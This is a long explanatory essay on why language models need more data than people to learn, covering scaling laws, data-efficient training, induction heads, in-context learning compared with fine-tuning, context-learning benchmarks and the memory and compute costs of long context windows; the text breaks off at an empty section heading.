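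Patel argues that models also need far more data than people to learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours. Including everything the teenager learned about moving objects in 16 years of life raises the total to some 93,000 waking hours, nearly 5,000 times as many. By Patel's estimate, that is still 1,000 to 10,000 times less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cars' networks have to fit on a computer in the vehicle, and small networks need more data. The companies also want the cars to drive much more safely than a 16-year-old. On the other hand, no company has yet trained a general-purpose program on 16 years' worth of videos and virtual worlds and then taught it to drive in 20 hours.

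Office skills show the same pattern, according to Patel. For each skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts, such as word-processing specialists, lawyers and management consultants, to write sample work and grading criteria. The model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person can also learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

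This fairly describes what it takes to put a skill into the weights, but it leaves out what a trained model can learn from its context window. A few remarks there may be enough for the model to start writing "unit" instead of "flat". The gap between the data people and models need to learn one more skill is therefore widest for skills that are too large or too hard to describe in a prompt.

Which resource the developer is trying to save also matters. Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, is different from compute efficiency, which concerns how much calculation a learner needs. A method can improve one while worsening the other. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the text available on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for a model's initial training grows fourfold each year. For years, developers had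 more text than they could process with the computation available to them, so it made sense to show a model each text only once. A method that needed half the text but ten times the computation would have been useless to them.

Children face the opposite constraint, since they hear a limited number of words but have a powerful brain to process each one. Choshen and colleagues think entrants in their competition are unlikely to use more computation than a child's brain does. Some of the difference in data therefore exists because developers chose to use less computation and more data. Developers can also accept the inefficiency, as Patel acknowledges, because they train a model once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

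### Evolution, the senses and other people

Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to shape the brain, so perhaps we should compare a newborn with a model that has already done most of its training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a model's trained weights. He counts its roughly three billion letters as three gigabytes, but there are only four kinds of letter, so two bits are enough for each and the total is about 750 megabytes. A model with five trillion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up over 6,000 times as much space. Patel concludes that evolution probably supplied good settings for learning and good loss functions, which determine what the brain tries to improve at, while the equivalent of training the weights happens after birth.

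But a little inherited knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Frank mentions the theory that infants start out with some core knowledge of objects, agents and events. The assumption that things continue to exist when nobody is looking would take up very little of the genome, and it lets a learner ignore many wrong ideas about the world. People playing Dubey and colleagues' disguised game were much slower when they couldn't use general knowledge of this kind, whether inherited or learned. The genome is too small to hold memories on the scale of a model's weights, but it could hold useful assumptions. Patel has another reply that is harder to answer. Even if evolution explains why people need so little data for their first education, pre-trained models still need far more than people do to learn each additional skill.

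Sensory input could account for more of the difference. Patel accepts that sight, sound and touch might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the ratio to as little as 100. But Patel objects that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent as everyone else. Most of the information that reaches the brain comes through the eyes, so if the volume of sensory data made people efficient learners, being born blind should severely damage a person's ability to reason.

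This is good evidence that the volume of sensory data isn't the explanation, though Patel cites no studies. It is weaker evidence that the senses play no part, because blind people can hear and handle things, and a modest amount of physical experience may be enough to show a child what most words refer to. Patel also claims that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. This seems doubtful for someone who grew up among fluent signers, since signed conversation is language too.

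Researchers have had little success training small models on images as well as text. No entry to the BabyLM competition that combined the two beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025, and in 2026 Choshen and colleagues stopped running a separate track for such entries. This may be partly because entrants received the images as numerical summaries produced by another network, whereas a child looks at things directly and chooses where to look.

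The Max Planck Institute's *Brains over Bots* favours another explanation, which is that children choose what to explore and so can get the particular information they lack. Frank adds that adults use simpler sentences with children and respond to what the child has just done. A model in its initial training gets whatever text comes next, whether or not it needs it.

In 2025, the BabyLM organisers let entrants train a small model with feedback from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 37.6 across all tests, barely more than the 37.3 of the organisers' interactive model, while the organisers' best text-only model in the Strict track reached 43.5. These results are little evidence of how much children learn from parents, who can see what the child is looking at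 and know what the child said yesterday. Social learning may well greatly reduce the data children need, but it can't depend on a lot of conversation, because children who hear a tenth as much speech as others still learn to talk and to reason about new tasks.

### The brain's larger number of connections

The brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, and Patel puts the largest models at roughly five trillion weights. Since larger models learn more from each token, the brain's size might explain its efficiency. We can check this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to the results of many training runs. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

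L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A and B are constants, and the exponents are a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. At the best division of the budget, a small shift in either direction makes no difference to the loss. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and pays for it with 1% fewer tokens. The size term falls by 0.34% of its value, and the data term rises by 0.28% of its value. These changes cancel out when

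0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

The size term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term. If limited data adds 0.100 to the loss, limited size adds 0.082, and together they add 0.182.

Now let the model become infinitely large. The size term disappears, so the data term can rise from 0.100 to 0.182 without making the model any worse. Because the data term depends on D only through the small exponent 0.28, this allows a large cut in data:

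(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data, which Patel rounds to ten. If one brain connection is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times the size of a five-trillion-weight model, and the same calculation gives a 4.5-fold reduction. Nobody knows how many weights a connection is equivalent to, but this hardly matters, because even an infinitely large model gives only an 8.5-fold reduction and the data gap between people and models is 50,000-fold or 500,000-fold. Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether".

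Among other things, the calculation assumes that developers divide the training budget between model size and data in the best way, which means about 20 tokens per weight. Patel's figures of 100 trillion tokens and five trillion weights match this ratio. But developers often train small models for much longer so that they will cost less to run, and Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000 tokens per weight. At that ratio, limited size adds over three times as much to the loss as limited data does. An infinitely large model could match the result with about 1/200 of the data, so much of a small model's need for text comes from its size.

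The law also assumes that the model sees every token once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026) separates the number of different tokens from the number of passes over them, since a developer who is short of text can still train on the same text more times. Too much repetition causes overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (May 2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law, based on hundreds of models trained with up to 16 passes over their data. The penalty is greater for larger models. With scarce data and ordinary training, a developer who keeps enlarging the model therefore never gets the full saving of 8.5 times, because the loss eventually starts to rise.

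Above all, the constants describe one way of training. If developers train differently, the curve itself can change.

### Training with scarce text and plenty of computation

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of web text, the amount Patel's adult has taken in. They first tried the usual remedies of repeating the text and enlarging the model, but both stopped working because of overfitting. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

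Their most important change was to a setting called weight decay. At each training step, the software also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero, so a weight stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. This discourages memorising. The best setting for large models turned out to be about 30 times the standard one, which means that a step at the full learning rate shrank each weight by 0.32% instead of 0.01%. Larger models now kept improving, and their loss followed a new curve, with N in billions of weights:

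L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

The exponent is 1.02, against 0.34 in the Chinchilla law. Doubling the model's size therefore removes half of the loss due to limited size, compared with about a fifth under the Chinchilla law.

They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each did better than the 3.43 that the curve predicts for a single model of unlimited size, possibly because each model learns different patterns in the text.

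Kim and colleagues extrapolate that an ensemble with an unlimited number of models, each of unlimited size, would reach a loss of 3.17. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. To match the best ensemble they built, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, it would need 3.75 times as much. The usual method in this comparison already included repeated passes over the text, so the saving is in addition to what repetition gives. Users wouldn't have to run several models, because one small model trained on the original text and text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of that ensemble's advantage.

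In the same paper, researchers took a Llama model with about three billion weights and taught it one more skill by training it further on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on four billion tokens, with their predictions averaged, scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests. A single copy trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The eight copies therefore needed roughly 17 times less data, though four billion tokens is still 20 times all the language that Patel's adult has taken in.

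Two projects from March 2026 went further. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopaedia article, up to 32 times. A single well-tuned model would need 1.48 times as much text to match one trained on both the originals and the rewrites. The figure rose to 1.80 when the Llama model instead inserted explanations into each document to show how one part led to the next. These gains add to those from ensembling. But the Llama model had learned to write from trillions of tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner with only 200 million could produce such useful text itself. The researchers expect that it could, given enough computation, and note that more capable models gained more from training on the rewrites.

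The other project reports the largest data saving for models trained from scratch. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) reports that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. The team reached this tenfold saving within a few weeks, which suggests that developers had not tried easy improvements while text was plentiful.

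These results all concern learning from little data before a model is released, and none of them makes a model better at learning during a task or keeping what it learned there.

### How much of the gap remains

Some researchers think most of the gap comes from how the comparison is made. In their view, the popular ratios compare an educated person, who has had a lifetime of sights and sounds, with a network that starts from random weights and learns only from text. They expect known methods to close most of the remaining gap by using more computation for each piece of data.

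If a person's senses bring the human total to 100 billion tokens, the ratio falls from 500,000 to 1,000. Dividing by 4.5 for the size of the brain leaves about 220, and dividing by ten for better training leaves about 22. Using both divisors in full overstates the reduction, because the text saved by larger models and by better training partly overlaps. Still, inherited assumptions, active learning and the model's much broader knowledge could plausibly account for the remaining factor of 22.

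If sensory input is excluded, the same steps leave a factor of about 11,000. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those billions of sensory tokens can substitute for text, and the abilities of people born blind suggest that most of them cannot. Part of the 11,000 must be due to the breadth of knowledge in leading models, which exceeds what any person has learned, but nobody has measured how large that part is. A direct test would be to train a model on only as much language as one person encounters, then see whether it can learn a new game from an explanation of the rules. In February 2026, Choshen and colleagues still described in-context learning in models trained on human-scale data as an open question.

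## Learning from examples in the context window

The small models trained on about as much text as a child encounters could not learn reliably from their context windows. Commercial models, which have trained on far more text, can do so even though their weights are frozen and don't store what they learn this way. The weights determine how a model combines the tokens in its context window, in a step called attention, so a new remark there can change everything the model writes afterwards.

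### How attention works

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks made of many similar layers. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately.

In the attention step, the model multiplies each token's vector by three tables of weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query represents the information that would be useful at this point in the text. The key represents the kind of information the token can provide, and the value is the information itself.

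Suppose the model is editing a report for the property manager and is about to write a rent. The software multiplies the current query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is a score that is high when query and key match. To keep the example small, say there are only two earlier remarks with one key each. The remark about stating rents in thousands scores 2, and the one about tenants' complaints scores 0. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

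share of the first remark = e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88

Attention produces 88% of the first remark's value plus 12% of the second's. The model adds this to the vector for the current token, which makes a figure in thousands more likely to come next. Each layer does this in parallel with many different sets of weight tables, each called an attention head.

The tables stay the same while the model is in use, but the keys and values come from the text. Every new remark adds keys and values that all later queries can match. A model with frozen weights can therefore learn during a task, if training has produced heads that use earlier text well.

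### Induction heads

Researchers at Anthropic found one such mechanism by examining the internals of small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads in different layers that work together. Suppose a report mentions a building called Marlow Court and later repeats the word "Marlow". The first head has already added information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Court" records that it followed "Marlow". At the second "Marlow", the other head, called the induction head, has a query that matches any token that followed "Marlow" earlier. It matches "Court" and raises the probability that "Court" comes next.

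This works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence the model has never seen, so it is a general rule rather than a memory of common phrases. One-layer models don't develop it, because the second head needs the result of the first.

Olsson and colleagues argue that the attention heads that repeat a name also match things that are similar but not identical. If the senior editor has changed "flat" to "unit", such a head could help the model make the same change to "apartment".

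"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Early in training, the advantage at the 500th token grows suddenly, and induction heads form during the same short period. When the researchers altered the network so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement occurred at that time too. Switching off the heads in small trained models removed much of the in-context learning. For large models, the researchers had only correlations, and they called their case circumstantial.

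*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later extended the switching-off experiment to somewhat larger models, which had to learn patterns in artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than guessing without their induction heads, but switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with three billion weights got much worse without its induction heads but still beat guessing, so it probably had other ways of learning from the sequence too.

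Models acquire this ability slowly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. A model can learn a client's rule from one remark only because of this earlier training.

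### Two remarks in one matrix

Models use induction heads to find and reuse something in their context. Researchers have also studied whether attention does something like training. The connection is easiest to see in linear attention, a simplified version without softmax, in which each score directly multiplies its value.

Take two remarks with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1), and values v₁ = (3, 1) and v₂ = (2, 5). Linear attention can store each pair as an outer product, a table in which every number in the value is multiplied by every number in the key. Adding the two tables gives a matrix M:

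M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

| | First remark | Second remark | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Bottom row | 1, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, 5 |

To retrieve the first remark, the model multiplies M by a query that matches the remark's key, q = (1, 0). This takes the dot product of each row of M with q. The top row gives 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3 and the bottom row gives 1 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), which is v₁.

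Now train a network on the same two pairs instead. The network is a single matrix of weights W that starts at zero, and it should output v₁ when given k₁ and v₂ when given k₂. Its loss is half the squared error:

L(W) = ½|Wk₁ − v₁|² + ½|Wk₂ − v₂|²

The gradient is (Wk₁ − v₁)k₁ᵀ + (Wk₂ − v₂)k₂ᵀ. At W = 0 this is −v₁k₁ᵀ − v₂k₂ᵀ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so one step with a learning rate of 1 gives

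W(new) = 0 + v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ = M

Reading the two remarks and training on them for one step produce the same matrix.

One step is a crude way to learn, however, and it worked perfectly here only because the two keys are at right angles. If k₂ were (0.6, 0.8), the query for the first remark would also match the second with a score of 0.6, and the model would retrieve a mixture of the two values, v₁ + 0.6v₂ = (4.2, 4). People make a similar mistake when they remember two clients' rules but confuse which client has which. Softmax reduces the mixing by exaggerating differences between scores. If the scores 1 and 0.6 are first multiplied by ten, the first remark gets 98% of the weight and the model retrieves about (2.98, 1.07).

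### Whether in-context learning is gradient descent

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues showed that a layer of linear attention can perform a step of gradient descent on examples in its context. The examples were pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function, and the layer had to predict the output for a new input. With suitable weights, its answer exactly matches that of a simple model after one training step on all the examples.

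Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extended the argument to ordinary attention with softmax by examining what happens when attention passes its output to the MLP. As a simplified example with single numbers, suppose attention outputs 2 without the editor's remarks and 3 with them, and the MLP starts by multiplying this output by a weight of 4. With the remarks, the product is 4 × 3 = 12. Without them, a weight of 6 would give the same product, because 6 × 2 = 12. Reading the remarks therefore has the same effect as raising the weight from 4 to 6.

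For vectors, let a be the attention output without the remarks and δa the change that the remarks make to it. The smallest change to the weights W that has the same effect is

ΔW = (W · δa)aᵀ / |a|²

The implied weight change is again an outer product. Dherin and colleagues tested the equivalence in a ten-layer transformer and found that the results with the remarks matched those with the altered weights to about one part in a million. They also fine-tuned a model on the examples it would otherwise have read in context. The weight changes from fine-tuning and those implied by the context reduced the error at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions.

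The equivalence is purely mathematical, because the computer never calculates ΔW or changes any weights. This is a good reason not to conclude that a chatbot trains itself while it reads. Calling the implied changes gradient descent also means little because, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any series of additions to the weights counts as gradient descent on some loss that can be constructed afterwards. The claim is informative only if that loss measures success at the task, and the evidence that it does comes from small models that learned linear functions.

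The implied change also depends on the query. If a different query made attention output 5 without the remarks and 6 with them, the matching weight would be 4.8, since 4.8 × 5 = 4 × 6. So no single new set of weights is exactly equivalent to having read the remarks. Dherin and colleagues approximated one by averaging over many queries, but tested this only on a single layer.

### Learning from context compared with fine-tuning

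If reading a text had the same effect as training on it, a model should draw the same conclusions either way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (May 2025), using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They gave the model invented facts, either in its context window or through fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Then they asked questions that required it to turn the facts around or combine them.

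One set of facts described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a film called *A Journey Through Time*. For the celebrities the model was tested on, the facts always gave the name before the description. The test gave the model a description and asked it to pick the right name from four, so guessing would give 25%. The model was almost always right when the facts were in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the same facts. During training it had seen other celebrities' names after their descriptions, and it kept choosing those names whatever the question.

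| Test | Material | Facts in context | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fictional celebrity from the description | 3,600 descriptions | Nearly all correct | Almost none correct |
| Reverse a comparison between nonsense things ("femp are more dangerous than glon") | 100 comparisons, each shown ten times | Noticeably better | Weaker |
| Draw a conclusion from two statements | 69 pairs of statements | Much better | Somewhat better than guessing |
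| Infer the properties of something when told only its category | 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Barely better | Weak |

A model can reason from a fact in its context whichever part of the fact a question starts with, whereas training on a sentence mostly makes the model better at continuing that sentence. In the example of the two editors, a model with the remarks in its context can therefore apply them more flexibly than a model trained on them. Learning from context can also take less data, because fine-tuning often needs hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well.

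Learning from context also had weaknesses in these experiments. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model did considerably worse from context, so it had relied partly on the names being plausible. A smaller version of Gemini did worse from context than from fine-tuning on some of the tests. In another experiment, the model had to learn an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With only a few examples, learning from context worked better than fine-tuning, but adding more examples to the context hardly helped, while fine-tuning kept improving. A person who practises a procedure would probably improve too.

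Fine-tuning can also do as well as putting the facts in context. Lampinen and colleagues had the model read the facts in context and write down what followed from them, then fine-tuned it on those conclusions along with the original text. This often worked better than leaving the facts in context. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from whether the model works out the consequences of a fact before training on it. They tested only Gemini models, though others had found that fine-tuned models from several developers fail at reversals.

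### Learning a language from a grammar book

Tests with invented facts show that a model can reason about what it has just read, but they don't compare the model with a person. Tanzer and colleagues (2024) made that comparison using Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia. Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025), so models can't have learned it in training. The learner gets a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and 375 sentences with translations, and must translate new sentences.

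Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) recount in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that a linguist scored 57.0 out of 100 on the task of translating from English into Kalamang. The score measures how many short sequences of letters a translation shares with the correct one. The best early model could take in only part of the book and scored 45.8. Later in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the whole book in its million-token window and scored 59.1.

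On this result, a model learned about as much as an expert from the same few hundred pages, which goes against the third claimed human advantage if we count only learning that began with the first page of the book. The human baseline is weak, though, because it comes from one person and a test of only 50 short sentences in each direction. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, point out that the person may also have learned from the test sentences. That would make the comparison less clean, but it is also the kind of online learning that people do without being asked.

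Aycock and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the book the model had learned from. They separated the example sentences and vocabulary, with their translations, from the grammar explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their scoring also took word order into account, so their figures are not comparable with those above.

| What the model had in context | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
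|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples made up less than a fifth of the book and accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In one translation direction, the whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the test's words appeared anywhere in the prompt. When they laid out the example sentences more clearly, with a word-by-word analysis of each, the difference shrank to 0.7 points. They found no evidence that the model used the book's explanations to translate.

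So the model and the linguist may have reached similar scores in different ways. People usually learn this kind of task faster when someone explains the examples. The model mostly looked up words and imitated sentences, which is close to what induction heads do. But it could use grammar for other purposes. Adding a long list of grammatical features, such as Kalamang's word order, to the translated examples made it slightly better at telling correct sentences from scrambled ones.

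The advantage of context over fine-tuning also depends on the task and the model. After an hour of fine-tuning on the example sentences, a small translation model with 1.3 billion weights scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. But when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on those sentences, it scored 6 to 12 points lower than with the sentences in context. Shaw and colleagues repeated the grammar-book experiment with Kanuri, a language of about 9.7 million people in and around Nigeria, and again found that translated sentences helped most. The models were better at conveying the meaning than at producing natural Kanuri.

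### New rules from a manual

Imitation can be enough for translation, but an employee also has to follow rules that appear only once in a long document. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in February, tests whether models can do this. "CL" stands for context learning, and the test is separate from Continual Learning Bench by Asawa and colleagues, which measures improvement over a series of tasks. The team, from Tencent and Fudan University, had experts write 500 documents containing knowledge that models could not have learned in training. One sets out the laws of a fictional country, and others contain new games, product manuals or experimental data.

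The documents average about 10,000 tokens, the length of one of the property manager's reports with its remarks. They come with 1,899 tasks, each with about 17 criteria, and a model must meet every criterion to solve a task. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This result also answers an old doubt that in-context examples merely remind a model of something it already knows.

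Given the documents, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, when they had to discover a rule from data instead of applying one stated in the document. They also did worse with longer documents. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

In one task, the model received the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and a request to launch an urgent delivery with a command that would override the safety checks. The manual contained no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified this and refused, and it offered a safe procedure instead. That procedure left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, as well as the drone's number and destination, which were in the user's request. The response met two of the four criteria and failed the task.

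Such near misses explain much of the low score. Zhong, Li and colleagues found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks in their run. A model must meet every criterion to solve a task. If a task had 17 criteria and the chances of meeting them were independent, a model would need a 96% chance of meeting each one to solve half the tasks. A new employee given the same manual would probably miss a few criteria too, so the 23.7% score doesn't measure the gap between models and people.

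The missed criteria still point to a real weakness. In 281 tasks, GPT-5.1 failed only one criterion, and three quarters of those criteria concerned local rules, such as a required label or the order of the steps, rather than facts. Clients care about such rules but rarely repeat them. Zhong and colleagues had the model list the document's rules before answering, then check its draft against the list and correct it. The lists covered 94% of the rules that the graders later checked, and the share of solved tasks rose to 28.14%. The best of twelve other methods, some of which searched the document for relevant passages, gained less than a point.

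GPT-5.1 therefore had most of the rules available but often failed to apply them unless prompted. The information people use at work is also usually less tidy than these documents. *CL-bench Life*, a companion test from April 2026, uses group chats, personal notes and activity logs, where the relevant information is scattered.

### When the context is cleared

What a model learns from its context lasts only as long as the context does. An agent's software can put records of past attempts back into the window, but according to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, there is no universal method for carrying what a model learned in one context into the next.

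The matrix M stores the two remarks. A training step would have written M into the weights, where it would still be the next morning. Attention instead computes M from the text in the window. When the firm opens a new conversation, the remarks are gone, along with their keys and values, so the model goes back to writing "flat".

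## What a long context costs and how well models use it

The firm could keep the remarks by never closing the conversation. By the end of the month, the conversation would need a window of 4.4 million tokens, but today's leading models offer about one million. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached that size in February 2024, and Anthropic followed two years later. OpenAI offered a million tokens with GPT-4.1, went back to 256,000 with GPT-5.2 and returned to a million in March 2026. The price tracker *Gemini 4 Neon API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists a window of 1.05 million for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026. Longer windows are possible, but they need much more computation and memory, and a model may use a long text badly even when it fits.

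### The work of comparing tokens

Each attention head in each layer compares every token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons per head. One of the property manager's reports, which is 10,000 tokens long including its remarks, needs 50 million. A full window of a million tokens needs 500 billion, which is 10,000 times as many for 100 times the text.

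The rest of the network's work grows only in proportion to the text, because each token passes through the MLPs once, however much comes before it. For short texts, the comparisons therefore hardly matter. To see when they start to, take a model built like Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers and 70 billion weights. Passing one token through the weights takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, or 140 billion. Comparing that token with n earlier ones and mixing their values takes roughly

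4 × 8,192 × 80 × n ≈ 2.6 million × n

operations, where 8,192 is the combined length of the queries in one layer. The two amounts are equal at about 53,000 tokens, or between five and six reports. By the millionth token, attention takes almost 19 times as much work as everything else.

### The memory for keys and values

When the model writes a new token, it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Computing them again each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Our example model has eight sets of keys and values per layer, known as key-value heads. Each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes. For every token, the cache therefore needs

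80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 megabytes for a token whose text takes up only a few bytes.

| Text in the window | Tokens | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| One report with its remarks | 10,000 | 3.3 gigabytes |
| A day's work | 200,000 | 66 gigabytes |
| A full window | 1,000,000 | 328 gigabytes |
| The whole month | 4,400,000 | 1,442 gigabytes |

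The weights take 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache for a full window takes more than twice as much memory as the model. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding this one conversation's cache would take five of them. A server can use one copy of the weights for many customers at once, but each conversation needs its own cache. The chips must also read the entire cache for each new token. Five H100s can together read about 17 terabytes a second, so this step alone takes 20 milliseconds and limits the model to about 50 tokens a second.

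Developers have already made the cache much smaller. In the example model, each group of eight query heads shares one key-value head. If each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values, a full window would take 2.6 terabytes. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves the cache but loses some precision. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that storing keys and values in compressed form had cut the cache by 93% compared with its previous model.

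Customers pay by the token. In November 2026, Google charged $3.00 per million input tokens for Gemini 4 Neon, but only $0.15 if its servers had kept the cache from an earlier request and could skip the computation. Suppose the window is full and the firm sends 100 more short messages. Each message requires the whole conversation as input, so together they cost about $300 without a stored cache and $15 with one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8.00 per million input tokens, with a 98% discount for cached ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A stored cache makes long conversations affordable, but it takes up hundreds of gigabytes between messages.

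### Cheaper forms of attention

The simplest way to reduce memory use and computation is sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the most recent few thousand tokens. With a 4,096-token window, the computation per token stops growing once the text exceeds that length, and the software can delete older keys and values. Information from further back can still reach the model indirectly, because each layer passes on some of what the layer below gathered. But the exact wording of a remark from Monday is unlikely to survive many such steps, so developers usually keep full attention in some layers. If 60 of the example model's 80 layers used a sliding window, the cache for a million tokens would fall from 328 to about 83 gigabytes.

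Sparse attention keeps the whole text but reads only parts of it at each step. In DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, from September 2025, a small scoring network rates all the earlier tokens, and the main attention step processes only the 2,048 with the highest ratings. At a million tokens, that is about one in 490. The scoring network still has to compare every pair of tokens, so its work grows with the square of the length, though each comparison takes much less compute. This method saves little memory, since the model might need any token later. If the scoring network gives the remark about rents too low a rating, the model writes the rent without taking the remark into account.

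Linear attention, the simplified version from the example with the matrix M, saves the most memory. It adds every key and value to one table whose size never changes. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the table has 128 × 128 entries, which take as much memory as the keys and values of 64 tokens. However, at most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another in 128 dimensions. With more keys, some must overlap, so the model retrieves mixtures of values, as it did in the example when the second key was (0.6, 0.8).

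Simple addition also copes badly with changes. If the key (1, 0) first has the value (3, 1) and later the value (7, 2), the table returns their sum, (10, 3). A refinement called the delta rule first retrieves what the table already holds for that key and adds only the difference:

M(new) = M + (v − Mk)kᵀ

Now the table returns (7, 2), and the old value is gone. This is useful when a client changes a rule, but the model may later be asked what the old rule was. In *Kimi Linear* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot used three layers of this general type for each layer of full attention, which cuts the cache by up to three quarters. It kept the full-attention layers because exact retrieval from a long text depends on them.

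### Earlier evidence that models misuse long texts

A model can attend to every token in its context and still miss the information it needs. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when the document came first and 63% when it came last. When it came tenth, the model got only 54%, slightly below the 56% it got with no documents at all.

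By 2025, models handled simple searches well, so researchers made harder tests. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi and colleagues wrote questions that shared no important words with the passage that answered them. A question might ask who had been to Dresden, when the text said only that a character lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. In *Context Rot*, Chroma, a database company, found that 18 models became less reliable with longer inputs, even when they only had to copy a text that repeated one word and contained a single different word.

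Softmax partly explains this. Suppose the one relevant token scores 10 and all the others score 0. With 10,000 others, the relevant token gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 10,000), or 69%, of the attention. With a million others, it gets 2%. It would have to score 14.6 to get back to 69%, so a model needs sharper matches as the text grows. Training can produce these, and these older results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

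### Finding a passage in a million tokens

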